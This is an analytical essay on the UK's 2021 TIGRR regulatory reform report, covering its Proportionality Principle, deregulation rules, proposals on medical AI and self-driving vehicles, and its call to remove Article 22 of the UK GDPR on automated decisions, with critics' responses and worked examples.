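# George Freeman and the 2021 TIGRR report: its proposals on AI, data and regulation

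## The taskforce, its authors and how the report was made

The TIGRR report proposes changes to how the United Kingdom regulates business after leaving the European Union. Three Conservative members of Parliament, Iain Duncan Smith, Theresa Villiers and George Freeman, wrote it for the prime minister, Boris Johnson, in the first half of 2021. They worked as the Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform (TIGRR), and the report is known by the same initials. The report is dated May 2021, but the government's page for the taskforce gives 16 June 2021 as the publication date.

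Little of the 130-page report concerns artificial intelligence. It also covers pension funds, gene-edited crops, offshore wind, e-scooters and traders' right to sell in imperial measures. AI comes up most directly in a five-page chapter on data, where the taskforce proposes to replace the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, and to remove its Article 22, which restricts decisions about people made solely by machines. In the health chapters, the taskforce asks for medical device rules that cover AI as a diagnostic tool, and for automated processing of ethics approvals for clinical trials. In the transport chapter, it asks for more trials of self-driving vehicles. AI would also fall under its general rule for all regulation, the Proportionality Principle, under which rules should match the risk, the outcome sought and the capacity of the organisation that has to obey them. The taskforce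 expected the government's forthcoming AI Strategy to set the wider framework for regulating AI.

The data chapter is short, but it drew attention immediately. The Law Gazette opened its story on the launch with the plan to replace EU-era data protection law.

### The law the taskforce inherited

Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020 and, after a transition period, stopped being bound by EU rules at the end of that year. Most of the rules stayed in force because Parliament had copied them into British law to avoid a gap. They became known as retained EU law, and Britain could now rewrite them itself. One example from the report is a regulation on port services. The taskforce thought it made sense for countries with publicly owned ports but little sense for Britain, whose ports are mostly private. Britain kept it anyway and would need an Act of Parliament to remove it.

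The UK GDPR came over in the same way. It is the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, and it governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. An organisation needs a legal ground to use such information, such as the person's consent, a contract, a legal duty, or a "legitimate interest" of its own that the person's interests do not outweigh. The organisation must collect the data for a stated purpose and take no more than that purpose requires. People can ask to see the data an organisation holds on them, and can have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, the data deleted. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, enforces these rules.

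Changing that law could disrupt the flow of personal data from the EU. The EU lets personal data flow freely to a non-member country only if the European Commission has found that the country protects such data well enough, a finding known as data adequacy. Without it, a German firm sending customer records to Britain must first set up its own legal safeguards, usually standard contract terms. When the TIGRR report recommended a new data protection law, the Commission had not yet confirmed its decision on whether Britain's existing law was good enough. Marshall, in *Brexit may provide regulatory opportunities, but ministers can’t ignore the costs*, an assessment for the Institute for Government think tank, warned that a major overhaul of the GDPR could lead the EU to withdraw adequacy, which would make transfers from the EU harder and more expensive. The report's data chapter does not discuss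 adequacy.

### The commission of February 2021

The government announced the taskforce on 2 February 2021. The UK government's *Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform (TIGRR) Terms of Reference* (2021) asked the three MPs to propose ways of using Britain's new regulatory freedom and to challenge the government's own emerging ideas. Ministers wanted opportunities to speed the "safe adoption of new technologies", lower barriers to entering markets and help productive firms grow, while keeping high environmental standards and worker protections. The taskforce was also to name sectors or regulatory frameworks to examine more closely later. The terms of reference do not mention AI or data protection.

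The taskforce was not to consider the government's general approach to better regulation, meaning its targets for deregulation and how it measured progress towards them, or which department was responsible for what. The authors do not seem to have kept strictly to these limits. Their first numbered recommendation is to bring back "one in, two out", a rule under which departments must offset each new regulation by removing others, which looks very much like a deregulation target. Two lines later they ask for a lead Cabinet minister for regulatory reform.

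They also changed one item when they restated their brief. The terms of reference included improving small firms' "experience of necessary regulatory requirements". The report's list of aims replaces this with reducing the "overall net burden of regulation" on start-ups and small and medium-sized firms. A government can improve a firm's experience of a rule with better guidance or a simpler form, whereas cutting the net burden points towards fewer or lighter rules. Johnson recalled the brief more loosely than either version. In the letter printed in the UK government's *Prime Minister welcomes independent report on re-imagining regulation in the UK*, he wrote that he had asked the three to "re-imagine, quickly and creatively, the UK's approach to regulation".

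### The three MPs

All three authors were former ministers. Duncan Smith, the chair, had led the Conservative Party in opposition, and Villiers had been Northern Ireland secretary and then environment secretary. Both had campaigned to leave the EU, whereas Freeman described himself in the Commons that September as "a former remainer".

Freeman spent fifteen years founding and financing companies around Cambridge, most of them biomedical, before he entered Parliament in 2010, according to his own account in *Former Minister of State at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. CSaP's *George Freeman MP*, a profile from a science policy centre at Cambridge University, lists his government posts as adviser on life sciences from July 2011, minister for life sciences from July 2014 to July 2016, and minister of state at the Department for Transport from July 2019 to February 2020.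 He therefore held no ministerial post when he joined the taskforce. Johnson made him science minister three months after the report was published, as Times Higher Education's *George Freeman replaces Amanda Solloway as UK science minister* (2021) reported.

In an article he wrote as the taskforce began work, Freeman said it would look for "quick wins" in fast-growing industries and promised "no big report or a thousand pages of footnotes". He listed eight fields, and under "Digital" he put "removing barriers to UK digital leadership outside the EU GDPR framework". The report has a chapter or section on every field he listed except biosecurity.

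Data protection law was on Freeman's list of barriers from the start, and had been for years. In the same article he recalled a report on the life sciences that he wrote for the Fresh Start Group of Conservative MPs three years before Brexit. The report called for "greater freedoms around data protection" and a retreat from the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators may restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. The 2021 roundtables therefore probably did more to add detail to this part of the agenda than to create it. That does not make the later proposals wrong, since a former life sciences minister might well know where the rules cause problems.

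Freeman denied that the aim was to cut protections. In a second article, *A high growth innovation economy is the UK’s way back to prosperity*, published by Reaction, he argued that in young industries such as digital health and self-driving vehicles "clear global regulatory standards are key to investment confidence". On this view, investors hold back from a product when nobody knows which rules will apply to it, so a country can attract companies by writing credible rules early, which makes regulation partly an industrial policy. The same idea runs through the report, which describes its approach as no "simplistic 'bonfire of red tape'".

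### Gathering the evidence

The three had until April, which they called "a very tight deadline". A small team of civil servants in the Cabinet Office helped them. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between George Freeman and Michael Ellis* (2021) records Freeman thanking the team, led by Will Hayter, for doing "a huge amount of work for us".

The taskforce gathered evidence through meetings, letters and an open invitation. The launch page, the UK government's *Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform* (2021), gave an email address for submissions on "opportunities to drive growth and innovation through regulatory reform". In that invitation, the taskforce did not ask which existing rules worked well or why. Some of the submissions are public. Boleat, Moynihan and Hewson published their three in *Removing the Barriers to Enterprise* (2021), through the Institute of Economic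 Affairs, a free-market think tank.

Freeman gathered some of the taskforce's input himself. APPG AgScience's *PM's Task Force on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform* (2021) is the agenda for a 75-minute "brainstorm" with him over Zoom on 22 March. It lists at least twelve guest speaking slots, mostly for farming and crop science bodies, which allows about six minutes each before any discussion. He also wrote to learned societies. In *Taskforce for Innovation and Growth through Regulatory Reform (TIGRR)*, Downs (2021) answered one such letter for the Royal Society of Biology on 26 April, shortly before the deadline.

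The authors say they met about 125 experts, collected more than 200 ideas and kept around 100 as recommendations. The launch press release, Iain Duncan Smith's *Taskforce for Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform*, gives "over 100" recommendations and more than 75 meetings and roundtables, while Freeman (2021) put the number of recommendations at 120 in *TIGRR*, a note on his website. The full list in Annex A has 17 numbered groups containing 92 specific proposals, of which fifteen concern clinical trials and two concern data.

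The report is less clear about how the authors narrowed 200 ideas to this list. They write that they judged ideas against their terms of reference and favoured changes that could happen quickly and have an economic effect within a few years. They describe no scoring or common method of costing. They sent ideas they lacked time to assess to the Cabinet Office and asked officials to look at them properly. They called the exercise "a rapid review" and acknowledged that it did not cover the whole economy.

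### Who was on the list

Annex B lists the organisations that the taskforce met. It groups data with life sciences and space under one heading, which includes the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised the government; Coadec, which lobbies for technology start-ups and also appears under finance; CogX, which runs a technology festival; and Digital Catapult, an innovation centre. Elsewhere, the annex lists Apple, Uber and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, along with many business groups and think tanks.

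The list doesn't include the ICO or any group that campaigns on privacy. The ICO's absence looks odd because the authors wanted to give it more to do. It would write the guidance on automated decisions once Article 22 had gone, and run a joint regulatory sandbox for health data, a supervised trial in which firms test products while some rules are relaxed. But its absence may not prove much, because the list includes five financial regulators and still leaves out those for medicines, energy and aviation, all of which feature heavily in the proposals. The authors also thank unnamed "government departments and regulators" for sharing their expertise, and the ICO may well have been among them.

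The absence of privacy groups is harder to explain. Many of the organisations the taskforce chose to meet had an interest in using personal data more freely, and none existed mainly to defend the people whom the data describe. A privacy campaigner could have sent one of the written contributions the taskforce received from think tanks and the public, which it does not itemise. The TUC might have spoken for workers subject to automated decisions, but Annex B lists only names and does not record what anyone said.

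### Whose report it is

The authors state that the report is "independent of Government" and that its views are theirs "as Conservative Members of Parliament". This independence was limited, since the prime minister picked the members, civil servants helped to compile the text, and the authors say they framed their proposals to support the government's general aims. It did mean that the MPs could recommend things ministers had not approved, and that ministers did not have to accept them.

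The three signed the report together and put no names to chapters, so readers can't tell from it who wrote what. Later descriptions credit different people. Marshall called it "Iain Duncan Smith's new report". Freeman's career page says he "led" the taskforce, although Duncan Smith was the chair. *About George* describes Freeman as the report's author and doesn't mention the other two.

The best clue to how the three MPs may have divided the work is Food Manufacture's August interview with Freeman, *How a UK regulatory overhaul could benefit food firms* (2021). He spoke of "the technology sectors that I have led on" and gave digital health and nutraceuticals (foods with claimed health benefits) as his two best examples, but did not mention data protection. In the MPs' separate statements in the launch press release, only Freeman mentions AI, as one of several growth sectors, and none of the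 three mentions the GDPR or Article 22. Freeman had wanted looser data rules for years, so he is a plausible source for the data chapter, but all three MPs signed the report, including its proposal to remove Article 22.

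## How the Proportionality Principle was meant to work

The taskforce blamed much of what it disliked in British regulation on forty years of EU influence. In a common law system such as England's, judges make much of the law case by case, and each ruling guides later ones. Continental European systems rely more on codes, in which legislators try to set out the rules in advance. The taskforce argued that EU law is code-based, that it grows complicated because it has to accommodate so many national legislators, and that it is then slow to change. It also thought the EU had applied the precautionary principle with "excessive caution" and so stifled some innovations, though it named none at that point.

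Under the TIGRR report's alternative, Parliament would set the aims and limits, regulators would write simpler rules within them, and case law would fill the gaps. The business department (BEIS) set this out in more detail in *Reforming the Framework for Better Regulation*, a consultation that opened in July 2021. An Act would state only what it prohibits or the outcome firms must achieve, and the regulator could change or waive the detailed rules without new legislation.

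The taskforce's best evidence came from banking. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Singapore and the United States all implemented the Basel III accord on financial stability through their regulators, whereas the EU mostly used legislation. Britain inherited the EU's rules, and the Bank of England had to assess more than 10,000 pages of EU financial legislation. This is a good argument for letting regulators write rules, but a regulator's rulebook is still a written code, even if it is quicker to amend. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, told the government that it had "difficulty in understanding" what a common law approach to regulation meant. The taskforce's argument is also in tension with its criticism of the European Court of Justice for reading laws in the light of their purposes, because a British judge applying an Act that states only outcomes would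 have to do something similar.

It also isn't obvious that the EU was to blame for so much. The taskforce itself reported that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had rated British regulatory practice the best in the world, and Britain earned that rating while it was a member of the EU.

### Risk, outcome and capacity

The taskforce wanted regulators to have six qualities. They should be proportionate, scaling their demands and support to the risk and the size of the firm. They should be forward-looking, preparing for technologies before they arrive, and outcome-focused, setting goals and leaving firms to choose the method. They should also be collaborative, working with firms and each other; experimental, making room for trials; and responsive, learning about a new market before writing rules for all of it.

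The TIGRR report treats proportionality as most important and calls on ministers to "mandate" it at the heart of all UK regulation. Its Proportionality Principle has two limbs. The risk limb requires a rule's design, implementation and cost to match the level of risk. Under the outcome limb, regulators judge firms by results instead of "tick-box" compliance, and when something goes wrong, penalties and remediation reflect the harm done and the firm's size and ability to pay. The report's summary, however, says regulation should be proportionate to the risk and to "the capacity of the organisation being regulated". This applies capacity to regulation as a whole, whereas the two limbs consider a firm's size only after a bad outcome. Under the summary's wording, a small firm could therefore be held to a lower safety standard instead of only receiving a lower fine.

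The taskforce gave a harmful data breach as its example of a bad outcome but did not work through the example. Suppose a ten-person start-up with a turnover of £1 million a year and a FTSE 100 company with a turnover of £10 billion each leak the medical records of 50,000 patients. A £200,000 fine would take a fifth of the start-up's turnover and might close it, while the large company would lose 0.002% and hardly notice. A fine of 1% of turnover would be £10,000 for the start-up and £100 million for the large company. Scaling the penalty in this way makes sense if the purpose is deterrence. The UK GDPR already goes some way towards this, since it requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and ties the maximum for the largest firms to their turnover.

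Remediation is harder because both groups of patients have suffered the same harm, which costs about as much to put right in either case. If the start-up's obligations shrink with its ability to pay, its patients get less. Compulsory insurance could cover the shortfall, but the taskforce did not propose it.

A small firm with a high-risk AI system is a harder case. Ten people can write a program that reads cancer scans and sell it to forty hospitals, so the firm has little capacity but creates a lot of risk. If the safety standard depends partly on capacity, patients get weaker protection because of who wrote the software. Basing it on risk alone would hold the start-up to the same requirements as a multinational, and the principle would do little for the kind of firm it was meant to help. The taskforce gave no rule for choosing between these approaches. A sensible reading would be that risk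 determines how safe and accurate the product must be, while capacity affects the fees the firm pays and the advice and time it gets to prove that the product meets the standard.

Under a policy dating from 2013, BEIS explained, departments assume that small firms will be exempt from a new rule if the rule can still deliver a large part of its benefits without covering them. The scan-reading start-up would probably not qualify, because its patients are among the people the rule is meant to protect.

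Some critics therefore thought that the principle added little. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that checks the evidence behind new rules, supported it in *RPC response to the Government consultation* (2021) but pointed out that proportionality was already a fundamental principle of British policy on regulation. In *Reforming regulation* (2021), Stanley, a former civil servant who had run two regulators, suspected that the principle was "a bit of fluff" and complained that the government's consultation contained no evidence that anyone had ever taken precaution too far. The committee was more sympathetic on that point, and suggested weighing the type, severity, likelihood and reversibility of each harm. Adding reversibility would be an improvement, because the taskforce's version does not distinguish mistakes that a regulator can correct from those it can't.

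BEIS's *Reforming the Framework for Better Regulation* (2022), which summarises the 188 replies to the consultation, reports that 86 of the 117 respondents who answered the question favoured a mandatory proportionality principle. That may not mean much, since few people would defend disproportionate regulation. Non-profit organisations split about evenly, and the most common objection was that high-risk areas such as public safety should keep a precautionary principle.

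### Sandboxes, scaleboxes and new duties

A regulator can relax some rules for a trial in a regulatory sandbox to learn whether to drop or change them permanently. The Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one for financial technology in June 2016, and regulators in energy, aviation, social care and data had since set up their own. The taskforce wanted many more across the country. It also wanted regulators to share data from the sandboxes by default, because earlier ones had run in isolation and others could not learn from them.

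Marshall thought this sensible, but the evidence came mostly from people with a stake in sandboxes. The taskforce reported "overwhelmingly positive" feedback from those it met. BEIS cited an evaluation in which access to a digital testing environment sped up development for 84% of participants, but neither finding covers the effect on customers.

A "scalebox" would help firms that had outgrown the sandbox. The taskforce had in mind companies with at least ten staff at the start that then grow by 20% or more a year for at least two years. They would get extra support from their regulator, perhaps through a single point of contact. The TIGRR report leaves open whether regulators would also relax any rules for them. This matters a good deal for an AI company, because the number of people exposed to its mistakes rises fastest when the company is growing rapidly.

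The taskforce also proposed giving regulators statutory objectives to promote competition and innovation, because it thought their incentives pushed them towards "better safe than sorry". At least nine regulators would have had both objectives: the ICO and the regulators for competition, communications, energy, water, aviation, rail and road, financial conduct, and payment systems. The ICO would have had to promote innovation among the firms whose use of personal data it polices.

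A regulator would publish how it had resolved any conflict between these objectives and its other duties, so that Parliament could judge whether it had given competition and innovation "sufficient weight". The TIGRR report proposed no matching check on whether privacy or safety had received enough weight. The Regulatory Horizons Council, an expert body that advises ministers on regulating new technology, had met the taskforce. It objected in its reply to BEIS, doubting that a duty to promote innovation should rank equally with a regulator's core purpose. But regulators face this conflict whether or not a statute mentions it, and publishing their reasons would at least make it public.

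### More power for regulators, more scrutiny by Parliament

Ministers often need an Act of Parliament to change retained EU law, and Parliament has little time. The taskforce therefore wanted regulators to do more through their own rules, decisions and guidance, and to face stronger scrutiny in exchange. The Commons Regulatory Reform Committee would be able to examine any regulator or reform proposal, with help from seconded experts and a body like the National Audit Office, which checks public spending. Departments would assess the effects of new rules on innovation, competition, the environment and trade, and an annual scorecard would rate departments and regulators on innovation.

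Marshall welcomed the scrutiny but warned that delegating more to regulators, making more use of secondary legislation and freeing the courts to depart from inherited EU law could all weaken the parliamentary oversight that Brexit had made possible. Stanley called the common law approach "a remarkable transfer of power away from Parliament", and doubted that having to explain themselves to distracted MPs would restrain regulators much. BEIS itself conceded that the approach could increase uncertainty, litigation and even the overall amount of regulation. The Regulatory Policy Committee worried that courts would replace regulators' judgement with their own, and suggested trying the approach in a few areas first and possibly excluding safety and consumer protection.

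Uncertainty would probably hurt small firms most. A FTSE 100 company can pay lawyers to work out what an outcome-based rule requires, while a ten-person firm may well prefer a checklist. Sir Mark Boleat, who had sent ideas to the taskforce, thought that a common law approach "may sound attractive in theory" but wanted worked examples before anyone scrapped existing rules on a large scale.

UKRN's *Response to BEIS consultation* (2021), from a network of British regulators, sets out a compromise in which rules are codified where the danger to health or life is higher, and outcome-based where society can tolerate more risk or where change is rapid. AI in medicine fits both categories, since it can endanger life and changes rapidly.

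### "One in, two out"

"One in, two out" is the proposal that fits worst with proportionality. If a new rule costs business £10 million a year, the department must find £20 million of savings for business elsewhere, however much good the new rule does. The Regulatory Policy Committee, in *Comments on the Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform (TIGRR) report* (2021), thought that this requirement would make departments watch costs and review old regulations. It wanted ministers to first decide how to measure those costs, because a narrow measure could conflict with aims such as net zero emissions.

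Stanley quotes an example from the government's own consultation. Ministers cut the maximum stake on fixed-odds betting machines from £100 to £2, at a cost to business of £450 million a year. Under "one in, two out" they would have needed £900 million of annual savings, and the benefits of less gambling harm would not have counted. The entire Red Tape Challenge, a deregulation drive that amended or revoked over 2,000 regulations between 2011 and 2014, had saved not much more than £450 million a year. The taskforce credited the Challenge with saving £10 billion over four years, a government figure that is hard to reconcile with the £450 million.

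Marshall called the rule "formulaic" and feared that departments would game it instead of seeking results. For example, they could hunt for savings that look good on paper, or win exemptions for their most costly measures. The Regulatory Policy Committee also expected pressure for exemptions, and noted that ministers appeared to have ignored an existing target for regulatory costs in recent years. Of the 96 respondents who answered BEIS's question about such a rule, 78 opposed bringing it back. However, only three groups representing small businesses replied to the consultation, and two of them were in favour.

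The public inquiry into the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire later criticised deregulation, including both the offsetting rules and the Red Tape Challenge, which the taskforce had cited as precedents. The inquiry found that a deregulatory agenda had dominated thinking in the responsible department after an earlier fatal fire. According to The Independent, matters affecting the safety of life "were ignored, delayed or disregarded".

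### What the framework meant for AI products

For AI products, the taskforce often wanted more rules. In law, a medical device is a product that diagnoses, prevents or treats an illness or injury without using drugs. Regulators used to deal mainly with hardware, which changes little after they approve it. Software can change more, and the taskforce drew attention to "adaptive algorithms", which keep updating as new data arrive. For example, a program might find 95 of every 100 tumours when the regulator approves it, then retrain on data from a hospital with different patients and find only 88. The approval would still be based on tests of the earlier version.

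The taskforce asked for a framework that would anticipate such products. Approval would depend on a robust system for managing data, and the regulator "could" add "some form of" monitoring once the product was on sale. That wording is too weak for a program that keeps changing, because monitoring is then the main safeguard. The TIGRR report also did not say how far a program could change before it needed new approval.

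The TIGRR report was firmer about bias. It noted that facial recognition had been biased against some groups, and called for rules robust enough to ensure that medical AI would be equitable and not discriminate. It also called for more resources and powers for the software group at the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, and for wider regulation of health apps, where it identified an "unregulated grey zone". Part of the reasoning was commercial, because patients and doctors will not take up technology they distrust.

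Under the taskforce's own "one in, two out" rule, however, the health department would have had to find savings worth twice what these requirements cost manufacturers. The plans to simplify clinical trials might have provided them, but the taskforce did not suggest this or propose an exemption.

For self-driving vehicles, the TIGRR report recommended more trials and a legal framework for using them safely on public roads. It proposed turning a test area in the West Midlands, with over 180 miles of road, into a sandbox for automated passenger and freight services. Companies would use the trials to gather evidence that their vehicles were safe and to win over a doubtful public. Road trials differ from financial ones, though, because pedestrians and other drivers bear some of the risk without having agreed to take part. The taskforce's economic case was also dated, since its forecast of £51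 billion a year and 320,000 extra jobs by 2030 came from a 2015 study for the motor industry's trade body.

Standards, meaning agreed written criteria for how to do something, would supplement the law. Industry writes many of them, and the British Standards Institution was already leading work on three for automated vehicles. The taskforce had little to add on AI in general. It called the government's upcoming AI Strategy a chance to set principles for "responsible and innovative AI standards" and wanted British regulators to work with foreign ones on AI. It didn't propose any test that an AI system would have to pass.

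### The "bonfire" and the cost of divergence

On the day the report came out, Freeman rejected the charge that leaving EU rules behind could only mean "a race to the bottom". The proposals on medical AI and the taskforce's insistence that it wanted no "bonfire of red tape" support him, but the general framework counts against him. The taskforce wanted government to create new regulation only when "absolutely necessary", and to audit all EU-derived law for further chances to deregulate. Marshall saw in the framework the "trappings of previous red tape challenges". ClientEarth's *Reforming the Framework for Better Regulation* (2021), a response from an environmental law charity, records a fear that the government's follow-up could weaken protections for the public. The Regulatory Policy Committee was friendlier, but its clear support was limited to better process: checks on how rules affect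 small firms, scrutiny by Parliament, fuller impact assessments and attention from the Cabinet.

Marshall's main complaint was that the taskforce had counted the gains from leaving EU rules and ignored the drawbacks. Besides the risk to data adequacy, these included a possible clash with the Scottish government over gene editing and a deeper trade border with Northern Ireland, which still had to follow many EU rules on goods, including medical devices. A company selling an AI diagnostic tool across the United Kingdom could therefore face different rules in Great Britain and Northern Ireland. The taskforce acknowledged that the Northern Ireland Protocol, the part of the Brexit deal that kept those EU rules in place, limited the reach of its reforms, but it did not consider what following two sets of rules would cost a firm. A ten-person start-up would find that cost much harder to absorb than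 a FTSE 100 company would.

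## The case for removing Article 22, and the case against

The taskforce left most of the detail of its general framework to regulators, but it was more specific about data. It proposed that Parliament abolish the legal right in Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which it saw as an obstacle to using AI for routine work.

### Article 22 as it stood in 2021

Article 22 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a "similarly significant" way.

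A decision is solely automated if nobody influences the outcome. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling* (2022), guidance from the last years of Article 22, gives the example of a factory that sets each worker's pay from a machine's record of their output. A warning for lateness falls outside the article if a clocking-in system flags the worker but a manager reviews the record before issuing it. Typing in the data or approving whatever the machine produces does not count as involvement. The decision must also have a legal effect, such as one on housing benefit, or a similarly significant effect, such as refusing an online loan, which rules out recommending a television programme.

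An organisation can make such a decision by machine alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, domestic law requires or authorises it and lays down safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. The ICO reads the first two exceptions fairly generously. A decision can be "necessary" without being essential, though the method must be reasonable and the least intrusive that would work. A bank that uses automated checks for fraud can rely on a general regulatory duty to prevent crime. To use sensitive data, such as health records, the organisation also needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

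A person whose case falls under the contract or consent exception can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The ICO expects the reviewer to have the authority to change the outcome and to consider new evidence. The organisation has one month to respond, or three if the request is complex. Section 14 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* provides separate safeguards for decisions authorised by law.

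### The "Framework of Citizen Data Rights"

Recommendation 7 was to replace the UK GDPR with a "UK Framework of Citizen Data Rights", which would give people more control over their data while letting it "flow more freely". Recommendation 7.1 covered people's control over their data, and 7.2 covered AI.

The taskforce argued that people tick "accept" on consent boxes without thinking. Large platforms benefit because they can ask for consent when someone wants to get in, and because they can afford to comply with the rules. The new law would therefore put less weight on consent and more on whether a use of data was legitimate and served the person and society. The taskforce also passed on a proposal for "data trusts", organisations that would manage people's permissions for them. Someone might tell a trust once that transport planners could use her travel records but advertisers could not,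 and the trust would then deal with each company. It might also collect a share of the money when a company resold her data. The taskforce suggested only that the government might want to explore the idea.

The TIGRR report argued that Article 5 of the GDPR, which limits the purpose and amount of data collected, stopped AI developers from gathering data before they knew its value and from reusing old data in new ways. It also argued that Article 22 made automation "burdensome, costly and impractical" because a company also had to maintain a manual process for people who opted out.

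The taskforce's main proposal was to remove Article 22 and ask instead whether automated profiling met "a legitimate or public interest test". The ICO would issue guidance on applying the test, along with the principles of fairness, accountability and transparency. The taskforce added that automated decisions should not rest on explicit consent alone, since people often give it without understanding it or cannot easily refuse. This is a good point, which Article 22 does not address.

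If ministers found removing Article 22 "too radical", the report's fallback was to keep the GDPR but permit automated decisions, end human review of them and allow "basic explanations" of how the organisation reached them. The chapter's last paragraph repeats the call to end human review and describes it as "particularly important". The taskforce seems to have cared more about ending human review than about removing Article 22.

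### What a loan applicant would lose

Suppose an online lender decides 10,000 applications a year by machine. If 2% of applicants ask for a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the 200 reviews take about 67 hours, or roughly two weeks' work for one person. Deciding all 10,000 by hand at the same speed would take more than 3,300 hours.

The taskforce's talk of people who "opt out" therefore makes the burden sound larger than it would be for this lender. The lender can normally use the contract exception, under which the machine decides every application and staff review only contested decisions. Staff time would rise to 667 hours if 20% of applicants complained. A lender with only 500 applications would have ten reviews a year, but it would still need a trained reviewer and a system that recorded how it had reached each decision. This fixed cost is probably the main burden for small firms.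 The taskforce gave no figures for how many people ask for a review or what one costs.

If an automated system refuses an applicant because her credit file wrongly shows a missed payment, Article 22 lets her send in her bank statement. Someone with the power to reverse the refusal must then consider it.

Under the main proposal, the lender would have to give "proper consideration" to her interests, but it could probably do that for applicants as a group when setting up the system. She would have no right to make anyone look at her statement. She could complain to the ICO. If the new framework kept the right to correction, she could also have her credit file corrected and apply again.

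The interest test would also add less than it appears to. The ICO explains that the GDPR requires a legal ground, such as legitimate interest, whether or not Article 22 applies. A person can also object to profiling that relies on legitimate interest, and the organisation must then stop unless it has a compelling reason to continue. The taskforce did not say whether it would keep this right. The test's advantage is that it would cover "all instances of automated decision-making", including those in which a person signs off the result.

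Under the less radical fallback, the applicant would still lose the review, which matters most to her, just as she would under the main proposal. She would keep her other GDPR rights, including correction, but might get a simpler explanation. That change would be small, because the ICO already tells organisations that they need not "confuse people with over-complex explanations of algorithms". It says they should describe what information they used, why it was relevant and how the decision is likely to affect the person.

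### How good was the evidence?

The taskforce's main figures on cost came from a survey in which 49% of business decision-makers reported spending more than ten working days a year on GDPR compliance, and 12% more than thirty. DataGrail, which ran the survey, questioned just over 300 people, all in the United States. A news item from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, *Study shows U.S. companies struggle with privacy regulation*, describes DataGrail as a privacy management platform, so it sells a remedy for the burden it measured. DataGrail's co-founder, Barber (2019), wrote in *Benchmarking the Cost of Compliance* that the respondents were privacy professionals at organisations "large and small". The survey is therefore poor evidence about British charities and small firms, which the taskforce most wanted to help. Ten days is only about 4% of one employee's working year,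 and the figures do not separate time spent on Article 22 from time spent on the rest of the GDPR.

As evidence of AI's benefits, the taskforce cited a 2018 study in the journal *Annals of Oncology* that compared a neural network with 58 dermatologists at recognising melanoma in magnified images of the skin. The study supports the claim that a machine can outperform specialists at a narrow task, but it doesn't show that Article 22 kept such a machine out of use, because Article 22 does not apply if a doctor weighs the machine's result before deciding what to do. The taskforce also stated, without citing a source, that accessing, collecting and sharing data were the "top GDPR-related barriers" to successful AI projects.

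Its account of Article 5 was partly right. The requirement to take only necessary data does stop a company from collecting information in case it later proves useful. But the GDPR forbids only new uses that are incompatible with the original purpose. *Stand Up for Privacy*, a reply published the next day by the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, pointed out that organisations can also reuse data for research and statistics if they add safeguards. Our lender could probably test a better credit model on old repayment records, but could not sell those records to employers to screen job applicants. The campaign gave a harsher example, in which the health service passes contact-tracing data to an employer who wants to know which staff joined a strike.

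The taskforce also wrote, incorrectly, that organisations "generally" need a person's consent to process data. Consent is one of several grounds, as the taskforce acknowledged in its next sentence, though it complained that organisations did not understand the others well. Its main example was the cookie banner, but JMW's *GDPR Adequacy Decisions and the Only TIGRR*, an article from a law firm, noted that the duty to ask about cookies comes from separate privacy regulations. Those regulations use the GDPR's standard of consent, but replacing the UK GDPR would not by itself have removed the banners.

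The taskforce was probably right that most people click through consent banners without reading them, but the fault may lie with the banners rather than with consent itself. According to the Open Rights Group, about 96% of Apple's users refused tracking when the company asked them simply. The group blamed the banners on weak enforcement by the ICO, to which it had complained about online advertising in 2018.

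JMW also disputed the claim that the GDPR is too prescriptive. Most organisations the firm dealt with complained instead that the law had too few clear rules, which left them unsure what to do. If that is typical, replacing Article 22 with a broad interest test would have made the problem worse.

### When human review does not help

The taskforce had a better argument, which was that Article 22 depends on whether a person was involved in a decision rather than on how good the decision was. The article stops applying once a person is meaningfully involved, even though the decision may still be wrong, biased or impossible to explain. The taskforce also argued that the law often bars automated decisions that would be better than a person's.

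The UK Parliament's Science and Technology Committee had heard similar worries in 2018. The Institute of Mathematics and its Applications told the committee that staff might "just rubber-stamp" an algorithm's advice, and University College London warned that people rely too heavily on machines they consider objective. The committee concluded that such decisions fell into "a grey area that may leave individuals unprotected".

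The law does not count rubber-stamping as human involvement, but rubber-stamping is hard to prove from outside. An official who approves 98 of 100 recommendations may have thought carefully about every one. The committee reported that European regulators looked for reviewers who regularly changed decisions. This test is awkward for a good system, because the more accurate the system is, the less often a careful reviewer will have reason to overrule it.

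Suppose the lender's staff would get 5% of the 10,000 applications wrong and its machine gets 3% wrong. Making staff decide everything would then produce 500 mistakes instead of 300. Article 22 does not require this of a lender that can use the contract exception, though a law that did would be a bad one. Whether human review reduces mistakes depends on how well staff handle the 200 reviews. If reviewers correct 40 of the machine's mistakes and make 10 new ones, the total falls to 270. If they correct 10 and make 20, it rises to 310, and the taskforce would have a real case for stopping the reviews. The taskforce offered no evidence on how often reviewers correct mistakes or make new ones.

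The TIGRR report gave no example of a better automated decision that Article 22 had blocked. The most likely cases are in medicine. A hospital that wanted a program to discharge patients from a skin clinic, with no doctor looking at the images, would need the patients' explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If the program were safer than the doctors, this requirement could be bad for patients. Parliament could solve this by adding an exception for such programs and keeping the right to a review.

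Rubber-stamping is also a reason to strengthen the law. If staff approve a machine's decisions without thinking, more people need protection than Article 22 covers in practice. Parliament could extend the safeguards to those decisions or define what counts as real human involvement, as it later did in *Automated individual decision-making*, the provisions that replaced the article.

### Who answers for a mistake

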